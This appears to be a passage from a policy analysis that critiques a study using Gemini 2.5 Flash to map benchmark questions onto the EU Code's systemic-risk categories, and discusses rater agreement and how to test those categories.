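Nearly 200,000 questions are too many for people to label, so the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label them. They first had experts label a sample of 597 questions and compared three models' labels with the experts'. Gemini's labels matched most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. On Landis and Koch's scale, these values indicate "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement.

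The researchers then worked out which capabilities and propensities could contribute to each of the four specified risks, because the Code doesn't spell this out.

| Specified risk | Share of questions with any link to the risk | Questions on the most directly relevant ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
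| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight or self-replication; five on autonomy |

The figure for manipulation is high because the researchers counted every question linked to hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods) or discriminatory bias. A wrong answer in a history exam could therefore count as evidence about manipulation. The 642 questions on manipulation itself make up only 0.3% of the total. The higher figure is nearly 300 times that, although both come from the same questions and rater.

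Even the small shares overstate how well the questions cover these risks. Of the 844 questions linked to loss of control, 813 are included because they concern misalignment, and these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which doesn't show whether a model would refuse to be switched off.

### How far to trust an AI rater

The kappas for Gemini are good, but they mostly reflect common labels such as hallucination and bias. The experts' sample was random within each benchmark, and Gemini labelled only 17 of nearly 200,000 questions as CBRN. If that count is right, the sample had only about a 5% chance of containing any of them. Prandi and colleagues could therefore learn almost nothing from it about how well Gemini recognises CBRN questions.

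This matters less because the shortage is so large. If Gemini had missed nine out of every ten CBRN questions, the true number would be 170, still less than 0.1% of the total. The researchers make a similar point about the abilities for which they found no questions.

The choice of benchmarks is a more important limit. The researchers left out confidential evaluations and specialised tests, including ones from SecureBio that, according to their own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both used. Their results therefore show that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements with popular general benchmarks alone, which few specialists would dispute, but not that nobody tests for hacking. Vanschoren could reasonably call cyber testing mature because that judgement rests on specialised tests like those OpenAI used in 2026 to rate GPT-6 Astra.

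The study also used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. Anyone repeating the study now would have to re-label the questions before comparing the totals.

### Does a policy category need to be scientific?

One could object that all this is too much to ask of categories that exist to divide up work and assign duties. OpenAI defended its first list on practical grounds, and a virologist can test a model without knowing whether a kappa study would show that raters apply "CBRN" consistently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) says that the categories in its catalogue overlap and are "not intended to serve as a taxonomy". The catalogue is meant to help people find risks they might otherwise overlook. Overlap is harmless for that purpose, since reading about the same risk twice wastes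 only a minute, whereas missing it could lead an engineer to release a dangerous model.

The objection holds when a taxonomy is used as a checklist, but not when it is used for counting. A regulator who read that 88.2% of benchmark questions cover manipulation might decide that the subject needs no more money, but would decide the opposite if the figure were 0.3%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that their classification by cause could help regulators design interventions, such as training requirements for risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for those attributed to AI systems. But their percentages measure how often documents mention each kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs. One reviewer sorted the risks, and a second might have produced different figures.

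People who borrow a definition may not apply it consistently. Ghosh and colleagues say they follow the OECD's definitions, but they use "hazard" in the engineering sense rather than the OECD's event-based sense. Two teams could therefore both claim to use the OECD's term and count different things.

Testing the Code's categories for agreement would take fairly few resources. Staff from several companies and regulators could independently sort the same 100 incident summaries, and a researcher could calculate kappa for each pair of people. The disputed cases would show which definitions need work. If most of them were attacks by unsupervised agents, the AI Office could add a rule that an attack counts as cyber offence when a person directed it and as loss of control when nobody did. If this rule settled 20 of the 30 disputed incidents in the example of the two officials, ten in each category,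 agreement would rise to 90% and kappa to about 0.80.

That rule might improve the statistics but worsen the response, because the cyber specialists might never hear about a software flaw that an agent had discovered. Giving each case a main label for counting and a second label for passing it on would avoid this. Slattery and colleagues use something close to the main label. They accept that their domains overlap but file each risk under the most relevant one.

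The 100 summaries would be useful again whenever the definitions changed. Vanschoren suggests officials should probably update safety benchmarks every six months. That is sensible when models improve quickly, but it makes it hard to tell a real trend from a change of labels. If people sorted the old cases under both the old and new definitions, they could see how many had changed category, and statisticians could adjust the earlier totals.
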